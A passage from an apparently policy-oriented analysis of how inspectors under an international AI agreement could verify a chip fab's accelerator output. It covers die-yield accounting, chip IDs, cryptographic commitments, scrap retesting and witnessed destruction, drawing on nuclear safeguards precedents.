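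Die yield and pass limits account for about seven-eighths of the margin in the table, but only because the inspectors have access to the production line. If they couldn't tell which products were on the wafers, a fab that also declared 5,000 wafers of phone processors a month could use 1,000 of those for accelerators. That would hide another 163,000 accelerators a year, as many as it could by hiding dies with bad cores. In the outside estimates of Huawei's output, uncertainty about wafers mattered far more than uncertainty about yield. Access to the line removes most of the uncertainty about wafers, which leaves yield as the main problem.

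### Where the comparison with MUF holds

The hidden margin exists because small diversions are indistinguishable from error, as with material unaccounted for. Once the Verifier has measured the yield on a sample of wafers, it can test for missing dies in the same way as for missing plutonium. With a spread of 10 percentage points between wafers plus chance variation within them, the standard error of a 500-wafer sample is about 0.5 points. At the error rates used for plutonium, the smallest understatement of yield the Verifier can reliably detect is 3.29 times that, or 1.7 points. This gives the 42% in the table of evidence and a margin of about 40,000 accelerators. With a 50-wafer sample, the margin would be about 127,000.

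The margin also grows with throughput. At the same percentage accuracy, a fab with ten times the output leaves ten times as many accelerators unaccounted for. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem because their goal of detecting a loss of 8 kg of plutonium is fixed, while plants vary widely in size. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) examines a proposal to monitor reactors by counting the antineutrinos they emit, which are nearly undetectable particles. The method works well for small reactors but would have difficulty detecting an 8 kg loss within 90 days at reactors producing more than a gigawatt of heat, which includes most power reactors. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) describes a test that could detect the loss of 73 kg in 90 days, about nine times the goal, with the same error rates as the MUF example (a 95% chance of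 detection and 5% false alarms).

### Where it breaks down

With perfect instruments, an honest plutonium plant would have no material unaccounted for (MUF), but 60% of the dies in an honest fab would still fail. The example fab's 2.88 million rejects weigh about 3.5 tonnes, and the Prover can be asked to produce them.

A Prover that understates its yield has to record 480,000 good dies as bad, whereas diversion into material unaccounted for (MUF) needs no false entry. The Prover then either keeps the good dies, which leaves too few rejects, or replaces them with other dies. This is much closer to misdeclaring the contents of a plutonium container, which inspectors can expose by measuring the container.

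Dies can also be counted. Each wafer has a fixed number of sites, and every site must end up as a passed die, a reject or part of a wafer scrapped whole. This balance has no measurement error. Fresh reactor fuel is a closer nuclear parallel than MUF. The IAEA checks it by comparing the serial numbers of the fuel that arrives at a reactor with the fuel factory's shipping records (*Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors*, 2009). Dies are much smaller and far more numerous than fuel assemblies, and inspectors would need a way to identify each one.

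The comparison with plutonium also fails because the Prover sets the pass limits. The mass of a plutonium sample doesn't depend on its owner's decisions, but even complete and honest test records give no single correct yield until the parties agree on those limits.

The IAEA estimates sigma from a record of past errors, but no inspectorate has such a record for die yields. When a Verifier says that it can't rule out a yield of 55%, it is usually relying on a few published defect densities and a choice of model. Multiplying this uncertainty by 3.29 would give a precise-looking number with no known false-alarm rate.

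Material unaccounted for (MUF) is a good model for a Verifier that has to work from declared figures, but a poor one for a Verifier that can handle the rejected dies. Nobody can weigh plutonium in a working reprocessing plant without error, whereas a fab's test records already contain its true yield. A Verifier with access to the dies could in principle use serial numbers, retesting and supervised destruction to reduce the margin nearly to zero, even at a large fab.

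### What would count as a significant quantity

Whether a margin of 40,000 accelerators is large depends on how many hidden accelerators would matter, and the parties have to decide that number. For nuclear material, physics narrows the choice. *Scanning of Vehicles for Nuclear Materials* (2014) explains that the IAEA's significant quantities, 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, follow from the materials' physical properties. Actual weapons may contain somewhat more or less, but the amounts are necessarily of the same order of magnitude. Nothing comparable determines how many accelerators a dangerous AI model needs.

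One candidate is the limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would require any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. The draft gives several reasons for this number. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. They would also take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the amount above which the agreement would ban a training run. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

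If each of the example fab's accelerators matched an H100, the limit of 16 would equal the declared output of a single wafer. But that limit covers how many chips may be clustered together without monitoring, not how many a fab may lose track of. The draft's standard for fabs is stricter, since it requires monitoring of every new AI chip from fabrication onwards.

Another approach is to start from the training run that an agreement bans and calculate how many chips could complete it in a given time:

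**chips = banned operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds available)**

The notes to the draft treaty assume that an H100 sustains about 10¹⁵ operations per second in training, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, about 32 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in a year. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a ceiling on training: 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. Reaching 10²⁷ in a year would take about 32,000 H100s. The proposals therefore imply significant quantities that differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

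The table adds Baker's range for a serious violation, 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and the size below which satellites may miss a data centre. It shows how accurately inspectors would have to know the example fab's yield to meet each threshold, and how many wafers they would have to test themselves to have a 95% chance of catching an understatement of that size:

| Threshold | Accelerators | Error in die yield | Wafers to test, of 60,000 |
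|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's cluster limit | 16 | 0.0007 points | All |
| 10²⁴ operations in a year | 32 | 0.001 points | All |
| 10²⁵ operations in a year | 320 | 0.01 points | Nearly all |
| Baker's lower figure; satellite limit | 10,000 | 0.4 points | About 7,100 |
| 10²⁷ operations in a year | 32,000 | 1.3 points | About 800 |
| Baker's upper figure | 100,000 | 4.2 points | About 80 |

Diversions as small as the three smallest thresholds can't be distinguished from chance variation in yield. Even a Verifier that knew the fab's long-run yield exactly could detect only diversions of about 1,800 accelerators or more, because the annual total varies by 540 from chance alone. An agreement with a threshold of 16 or 320 accelerators therefore can't rely on yield calculations and has to track every die. With a threshold of 10,000, sampling is possible but laborious, since inspectors would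 have to test about an eighth of the fab's wafers. The largest threshold would require testing only 80 wafers a year, which would be easy.

These figures assume each accelerator is as powerful as an H100. Weaker accelerators would make the thresholds easier to meet, because the Prover would need more of them. If each had 80% of an H100's speed, the limit of 16 would become 20. The figures also apply to one fab. If a state has five such fabs and the threshold is 10,000 accelerators for the whole country, the inspectors have to split that allowance among the fabs.

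Detection time matters as well as quantity. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium in spent fuel within 90 days. At ten hidden points of yield, the example fab would accumulate 10,000 undeclared accelerators' worth of dies in about 15 days. At one hidden point, this would take five months. Closing the balance once a year would easily reveal ten hidden points, but only after the Prover had made dies for up to 240,000 accelerators. The Prover would still have to package and install them, which gives inspectors some extra time.

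The threshold would also have to fall over the years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities, and newer chips do more operations per second, so fewer accelerators would be enough. Neither trend affects the 8 kg threshold for plutonium. The notes to the draft treaty already mention lowering the limit from 16 H100s to 8.

A fairly large margin may be tolerable at first. Koopmanschap and Barten find that about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips made so far have a known owner. They think much of the rest can also be traced, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Cutting one fab's margin from 40,000 accelerators to 10,000 would add little security while a Prover might already have many times that number. This argument weakens over time because old chips wear out and become outdated, so a secret programme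 would increasingly depend on new ones.

### Who decides how much uncertainty to accept

Whether 10,000 hidden accelerators are tolerable is a political judgment that no calculation can settle. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, makes this point about AI agreements in general, using the example of the nuclear test ban talks between the United States and the Soviet Union in early 1963. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would need on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. Neither number came from a seismologist; both were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. The talks also stalled on other issues, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

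Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which technical evidence limits the range of reasonable positions but doesn't settle which is right. Opponents of a test ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible, but estimates of how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters emphasised the difficulty of muffling a test and the consequences of being caught.

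Fab accounting would give both sides of the same dispute arithmetically correct numbers to cite. An opponent could say that the example fab might be hiding 1.44 million accelerators, because its wafer count doesn't rule that out. A supporter could answer that tests on 500 wafers would reduce the figure to 40,000. Between these two figures, a different α or a looser pass limit could move the estimate by 100,000 or more.

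The demand for certainty can also make an agreement harder to reach. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears espionage restricts access, the restrictions leave more uncertainty, and domestic critics use the uncertainty to demand more access. His article is about monitoring training runs, but die yields are a good example because foundries treat them as commercial secrets. A foreign government could learn from SMIC's yields how well China is coping with export controls. If SMIC refused to disclose them for that reason, the Verifier would have to use a higher Y(max), and the margin could grow from 40,000 accelerators to 360,000.

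Daley proposes joint testing before negotiating positions become fixed. A group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, although he thinks AI can't wait that long. For fabs, engineers from both sides could estimate a willing foundry's yield from its wafer counts, die sizes and test structures, then compare their estimates with its test records. A few dozen such exercises on different products would give the parties a rough equivalent of the IAEA's record of past errors, and they could then replace the guess in Y(max) with a figure based on experience. They would first have to agree on the pass limits, since different limits give different yields.

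## Serial numbers, retested scrap and witnessed destruction

Even a good estimate of yield leaves room for hidden dies. A Verifier that can handle the dies themselves could stop estimating and account for every die site instead. Over a year, the Prover's figures would have to satisfy

**die sites on finished wafers = dies packaged + increase in the die bank + rejects presented as scrap**

Suppose the example fab declares a yield of 40% but really reaches 50%, and the Prover wants the extra 480,000 good dies for a secret programme. It has to present 2.88 million rejects but has only 2.4 million. Inspectors no longer have to trust the declared yield, because the Prover must hand over every die it declares as a reject.

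Counting the scrap shows whether any dies are missing. The Prover could replace missing dies with dummies, so inspectors also have to check that the dies are genuine. It could also hide good dies among the rejects and take them back later, so inspectors would retest a sample and guard the scrap until it is destroyed.

Rejected dies are easier to count by the wafer than one at a time. Before sawing, workers normally stick the wafer to a sheet of tape in a metal frame. After sawing, a machine picks off the dies that passed and leaves the rejects in place. In the worked example, an average frame would have 32 gaps and 48 rejected dies. The fab would produce about 165 frames a day, and a camera system could check each one against that wafer's test results.

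The same rule can apply after packaging. At a declared assembly yield of 85%, 144,000 packages a year fail, and the packaging house would have to present them too.

### Wafer maps and chip IDs

Testers commonly store the results behind a wafer map in the Standard Test Data Format (STDF), which lists the bin each die went into. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) suggests searching these files for missing dies to catch a rogue employee shipping defective chips out of a foundry. An STDF file also records every change made to it. This protects well against an employee, but a company that owns the tester can write a false result from the start, so the file would show no later edit.

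The electronic chip ID (ECID) links a die to its place in the map. Naci Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, explains that it typically encodes the wafer lot, the wafer number and the die's coordinates. The tester burns it into one-time fuses. An inspector can later read it through four or five test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package, and so trace an accelerator in a data centre to one site on one wafer.

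Changing the number afterwards is difficult. An attacker can blow more fuses but can't restore a blown one, so tampering usually damages the number instead of producing one the attacker chose. A designer could expose even a lucky change by storing each bit beside its opposite, since an extra blown fuse would create an impossible pair. Rebuilding a fuse means opening the package and working on the bare silicon with a focused ion beam, one chip at a time, and laboratories can look for signs of repackaging. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for AI agreements should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA verification does, since making it impossible is unrealistic. The ECID comes close to that standard once the chip has left the tester.

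The Prover chooses each die's ID at the tester, so it could burn the same ID into two dies, register one and hide the other. Inspectors who read either chip would find a valid entry, and they would notice the copy only if they read both. The site count is the better defence, because the hidden die also came from a site on the wafer and would be missing from the scrap.

Many rejects may have no ECID. Burning a number into a dead die serves little purpose, and a number can't be read from a die with a short circuit. An agreement could require the fab to laser-mark the wafer code and site number on the back of every die, working or not, before sawing.

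Any check of serial numbers also needs a list to compare them with, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out for inspections of data centres. The paper also describes a 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One of them had allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors at a fab should therefore choose the frames and read the marks themselves, and confirm in advance who will accompany them.

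### A fingerprint of the foundry's records

Cankaya mainly proposes that TSMC protect its archive of chip IDs from later tampering. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about its 2-nanometre process. Investigators found that they had taken more than 1,000 confidential images. Cankaya argues that insiders with such access might also edit production records to hide diverted chips.

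The remedy uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing one character of the file produces an entirely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same number. TSMC would hash each chip's record, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one number remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final number is its root. TSMC would publish the root and keep the records private. If anyone later altered a record, the root recomputed from the records would no longer match the published one.

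The foundry could also reveal one record without showing the rest. It would give the record and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, and anyone could recompute the root from them. For the worked fab's 4.8 million sites, this takes 23 hashes, less than a kilobyte.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a similar system for nuclear weapons. In their example, North Korea would commit to a full list of its nuclear sites at the start of talks and reveal them one at a time as the talks advanced. Each record includes a random number so that outsiders can't find its contents by guessing. Chip records would need this too, because lot numbers and coordinates follow regular patterns, and anyone shown a neighbouring hash could try every plausible chip ID until one matched. The design also includes a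 random number from the other side, which proves that the declaring state made its commitment after receiving that number.

Their tree has a place for every point on a map, including the empty ones. A grid with one-minute spacing in latitude and longitude has 151,200 points for North Korea, where they expected 100 to 200 sites. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open that entry. If the entry listed no site, a special inspection would follow.

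A fab's tree could have an entry for every die site, whether the die passed or failed. An inspector who found an accelerator anywhere in the world, perhaps through a smuggler, defector or police raid, could read its ECID and ask the foundry to open the matching entry. If the entry lists the die as a reject, the declaration was false. Cankaya suggests that TSMC publish a new root for each batch of IDs without revealing the batch size, but inspectors would need the size to count accelerators.

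The root proves that nobody has changed the records since TSMC published it, but not that they were true to begin with. Philippe and colleagues rely on site inspections to establish that. In a footnote, Cankaya calls a false original record a "somewhat contrived" threat, because someone would have had to make unregistered chips before governments wanted secret ones. This is a fair answer for TSMC's old archive but a much weaker one for a fab that starts to cheat when an agreement begins, since its false entries would go into the tree with the true ones. Even then, the Prover would have to keep all later evidence consistent with its false entries.

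### How many rejects to retest

Baker's sampling formula for registered chips also works for scrap. If 1% of the rejects work, inspectors need to test 299 randomly chosen rejects for a 95% chance of finding at least one working die. The chance that all 299 are dead is 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. If 0.1% work, they need to test about 3,000. The size of the pile hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. In the worked fab, 1% of the rejects is 28,800 dies, enough for 14,400 accelerators, and 0.1% is enough for 1,440. If all 480,000 good dies were in the pile, they would be a sixth of it, and inspectors would need to test only 17.

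The table uses the same calculation for the thresholds from the last section. It also applies to dummies.

| Hidden accelerators | Good dies or dummies among the rejects | Share of the pile | Dies to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 0.001% | About 257,000 |
| 320 | 640 | 0.02% | About 13,400 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.7% | 430 |
| 32,000 | 64,000 | 2.2% | 134 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 6.9% | 42 |

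To detect 10,000 hidden accelerators by measuring yield, inspectors had to test about 7,100 wafers, or 568,000 dies. Checking scrap requires testing only 430 dies, because inspectors are looking for dies that shouldn't be in the scrap rather than comparing two averages that both vary by chance.

However, some good dies will be scrapped by accident. If the fab wrongly rejects a quarter of a percent of its working dies, it will scrap 4,800 good ones each year. A sample of 430 would then include at least one of them about half the time, even at an honest fab. Inspectors could instead test about 1,060 dies and investigate if five or more worked. That would keep the false-alarm rate under 5% and still give a 95% chance of detecting 20,000 additional good dies. It would not work for a threshold of 320 accelerators, because 640 additional good dies would be too few to distinguish from the accidental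 rejects.

Dummies have no innocent explanation, so the numbers in the table apply to them if inspectors can recognise them. A blank piece of silicon is easy to spot. A more careful Prover could print only the top layers of the design, so that the die looked right but was electrically dead. To detect this, inspectors would have to strip the layers off some dies, or cut them open, and check for transistors underneath.

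The most convincing dummy is a real dead die of the same design, but the Prover would need a supply of them. At a yield of 50%, collecting 480,000 extra dead dies would require processing 12,000 undeclared wafers, which should show up in the wafer count.

Nuclear inspectors sort falsified items by how much material is missing. In a gross defect, all or most of it is missing, as with a dummy. In a partial defect, a substantial part is missing, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and a thief wants 8 kg. The thief could empty 4 cans, take half the contents of 8, or take 1% from each of 400. For a 95% chance of including at least one affected can, inspectors need to check about 530 cans in the gross case, 310 in the partial case and 6 in the bias case. Inspectors can therefore use a quick, rough measurement on many cans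 and send samples from only a few to a laboratory.

At a fab, a dummy corresponds to a gross defect, a die recorded as dead although most of its cores work is similar to a partial defect, and a die that fails only because the pass limit is slightly too strict is the nearest thing to a bias defect. An accelerator takes two dies in each case, so subtler cheating does not involve many more dies, and inspectors would still need to run a precise test on hundreds of them. Fewer tests would be enough only if the hidden dies were weaker. If each had half the computing power, the Prover would need 40,000 of them to match 10,000 full accelerators, and 215 retests would be enough.

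### Destroying the rejects under watch

If inspectors watch the rejects being ground to powder, it hardly matters whether some of them worked. Grinding them should be practical, because silicon is brittle and the fab in the worked example produces about 3.5 tonnes of rejects a year, less than 10 kg a day.

Grinding up scrap dies would also settle the argument over pass limits, because a designer that wanted to keep a die with 15 working cores would have to register it as good.

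Baker proposes a similar procedure for old AI chips, since an owner could claim to have melted chips that it had diverted. Inspectors would watch specified steps, and unattended cameras would record them. Arms control treaties have required destruction on a larger scale. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated more than 2,600 missiles under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles.

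The Prover could swap good dies for dummies between the tester and the grinder. Sealed containers and cameras would protect the rejects during this time, and inspectors should take their sample just before destruction. If a camera failed, they would have to repeat the count and draw a new sample.

Baker suggests that data centres should keep chips for a minimum period before moving them on, so that visiting inspectors always have chips to check. A fab could likewise hold its rejects for 30 days. The fab in the worked example would then have about 240,000 dead dies on some 5,000 frames at any time, and inspectors could arrive unannounced and choose from them.

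Engineers will object that they need dead dies to find out why they failed. They could borrow a limited number, with each die still recorded in the inventory. A limit of 1,000 borrowed dies at any time would let the fab hide at most 500 more accelerators, even if every die secretly worked. A yearly allowance would be riskier, because the total could grow each year. Engineers often cut up the dies they study, so inspectors would have to match the returned fragments to the missing die.

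As an alternative to supervised destruction, Baker mentions storing old chips until they are obsolete. Storage would let engineers re-examine last year's failures, but it is less suitable for fresh rejects because a designer may later find a use for partly working dies. An agreement that allowed storage would have to require that the rejects stay sealed for years.

### Watching the gate

The INF Treaty is also the best precedent for monitoring what leaves a factory. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

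The inspectors stayed outside the factories. According to Baker, they monitored the perimeter with fences or cameras and motion detectors. Large objects could leave only through a few designated exits, where inspectors measured or weighed outgoing loads and used an X-ray scanner when necessary. They had to examine only objects big enough to hold a banned missile.

An accelerator die weighs 1.2 grams and fits in a pocket. The dies for 10,000 accelerators, at two dies each, weigh 24 kg and would fit in a suitcase, so inspectors would have to search people as well as trucks. Foundries already limit what staff carry in and out, but inspectors could not rely on those checks alone because the guards work for the Prover.

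Gate monitoring is more useful for whole wafers than for cut dies. Whole wafers are 300 millimetres wide, break easily and normally travel in special boxes. At a 50% yield, uncut wafers with enough good dies for 10,000 accelerators would fill 20 boxes. Inspectors at the gate could read the code on every outgoing wafer and check that the next site received it. If the fab cuts its wafers on site, the gate becomes much harder to monitor, and inspectors have to rely mostly on the site count.

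A fab's perimeter can be hard to define. SemiAnalysis reports that an automated overhead track carries wafers between two SMIC fabs, which makes them effectively one plant, although US export rules treat them as separate. Inspectors would need a fence around both buildings or a checkpoint on the track. The INF parties dealt with a similar problem by banning unobstructed underground passages out of the monitored plants.

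Inspectors at a gate also cover only one site. Some years after the inspectors left Votkinsk, Russia developed a missile that the treaty banned, and Baker notes that the United States took about five years to accuse it of the violation.

Gate inspections have usually involved two rivals inspecting each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral ones much more often use an international body. The researchers prefer a new international organisation for AI. A bilateral deal between the United States and China that followed the INF model would put Chinese inspectors at the gates of American fabs.

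### Patterns across lots

Site-by-site records would also let inspectors check whether the declared failures look real. Real defects cluster, dies near the edge of a wafer tend to fail more often than those near the centre, and a faulty machine affects the lots that went through it. A careless Prover that removed the same ten dies from every wafer would leave an obvious pattern.

A fab that was careful about hiding good dies would reject them at random. Suppose its software marks every fifth good die as dead, which turns a true yield of 50% into a declared 40%. This changes neither the ratio between edge and centre yields nor the way failures cluster. It has the same effect as about 0.034 extra stray particles per square centimetre (ln(1.25) ÷ 6.65, where 6.65 cm² is the die area).

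Real particles would also land on other products, so a phone processor of one square centimetre that went through the same machines should lose about 3.3% of its output to the particles. If it doesn't, the Prover has to name a processing step that only the accelerators go through, and inspectors can look for defects at that step.

Test times provide another check. Testers often stop at the first serious failure, so dead dies take less time than good ones. Suppose a good die takes ten minutes and a dead one takes one minute on average. A wafer with 80 dies would take 368 minutes at the declared yield of 40%, but 440 minutes, about 20% longer, at the true yield of 50%. An independent clock or power meter on the tester would record the difference. The Prover could hide the difference by always running its testers longer, but it would have to do so from the beginning.

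### When the Prover runs the tests

These checks leave the Prover in charge of the testers, so an inspector who retests a good die on the Prover's machine may see it fail again. Nuclear inspectors deal with untrusted equipment partly by measuring standards whose values they already know. Fab inspectors could keep a set of dies tested elsewhere and slip a few into each batch. If a good one fails, the tester or its programme is at fault. The Prover's software might recognise these dies by their ECIDs, so inspectors would need to change the set often or use dies without ECIDs.

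Inspectors could also take the sample away for testing. Shavit suggests bringing installed chips to a neutral site for inspection, and scrap dies are much easier to move than servers in use. The neutral laboratory would still need the designer's test programme, which the designer may refuse to share. One partial solution is for the designer to deposit a copy with the laboratory and publish its hash, so that anyone could tell if the fab later used a different version. Another is to use the circuits that many chips contain for testing their own memory and logic, which inspectors could run without the full programme. These built-in tests would miss some faults, so inspectors would have to expect some defective dies to pass.

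If the designer refused all of this, the agreement could drop retesting and rely on the count, the checks for dummies and the grinder. Inspectors would then lose their warning that someone was putting good dies in the scrap, and would have to depend entirely on the seals and cameras.

Interviewing staff provides a check that doesn't depend on the tester. Falsifying test results might take only a few lines of code and a handful of engineers, but moving hundreds of thousands of dies out of a guarded store would take more people. Baker and colleagues suggest that inconsistencies in interviews could reveal violations. At a fab, inspectors could ask the operators of the picking machines about particular shifts and compare the answers with the logs.

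### Trade secrets

Foundries keep their yields secret, and a competitor could learn far more from wafer maps than from an average yield, because the maps show where dies fail and which lots went wrong. Much of this can be hidden with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a record follows a rule without revealing the record. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines such proofs with linked commitments that track individual warheads, so that states could show that their declarations obey a treaty's limits. A fab could similarly prove that each site on each wafer has exactly one entry and that the dies listed as good match the register.

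Governments could disagree over whether to trust the hash function, because one might suspect that its rival had designed a weakness into the standard. The warhead proposal combines one function from the American SHA family with one from the Russian GOST family, so neither side has to rely on the other's standard. An agreement with China could pair SHA with SM3, the Chinese standard.

The average yield is much harder to hide. Anyone who knows that 4.8 million sites produced 1.92 million good dies can calculate it, and inspectors at the grinder can see how much scrap there is. SMIC and the Chinese government would have to accept that the inspectors would learn the average yield, and the agreement could at most restrict whom they told.

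### Chips and scrap from before the agreement

Site accounting begins on the day inspectors arrive, so it doesn't cover accelerators that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement controls all new production, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when a state joins. That search could still be large. Koopmanschap and Barten report 4.5 million frontier AI chips that Epoch had not traced to a particular company. Of these, 1.12 million belong to owners in China and the other 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

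If TSMC's archive is as complete as Cankaya assumes, it should include the nearly three million Ascend dies that reached Huawei through Sophgo, and inspectors could check Huawei's declared stock against their IDs. There is no comparable outside record for SMIC's dies. SMIC could publish a root for its own archive now, before an agreement gives it a stronger reason to falsify the records. That would make them more credible, though they might still be false.

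Dies that failed before the agreement would also make good dummies, because they have the right design, don't work and appear in no register. If the fab in the worked example had kept its rejects, two months' worth would be enough to replace the 480,000 good dies it wanted to hide. Inspectors could ask the fab to grind its old scrap in front of them, but they couldn't be sure it had handed over everything.

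A more reliable method would be for the designer to add a new symbol to one of the chip's patterned layers when the agreement starts. Inspectors would then refuse any reject without it. The designer would need at least one new mask, and the Prover would find it very hard to add the symbol to a finished die. Wafers already past that layer would also lack the symbol, so inspectors would have to list them by their codes on the first day.
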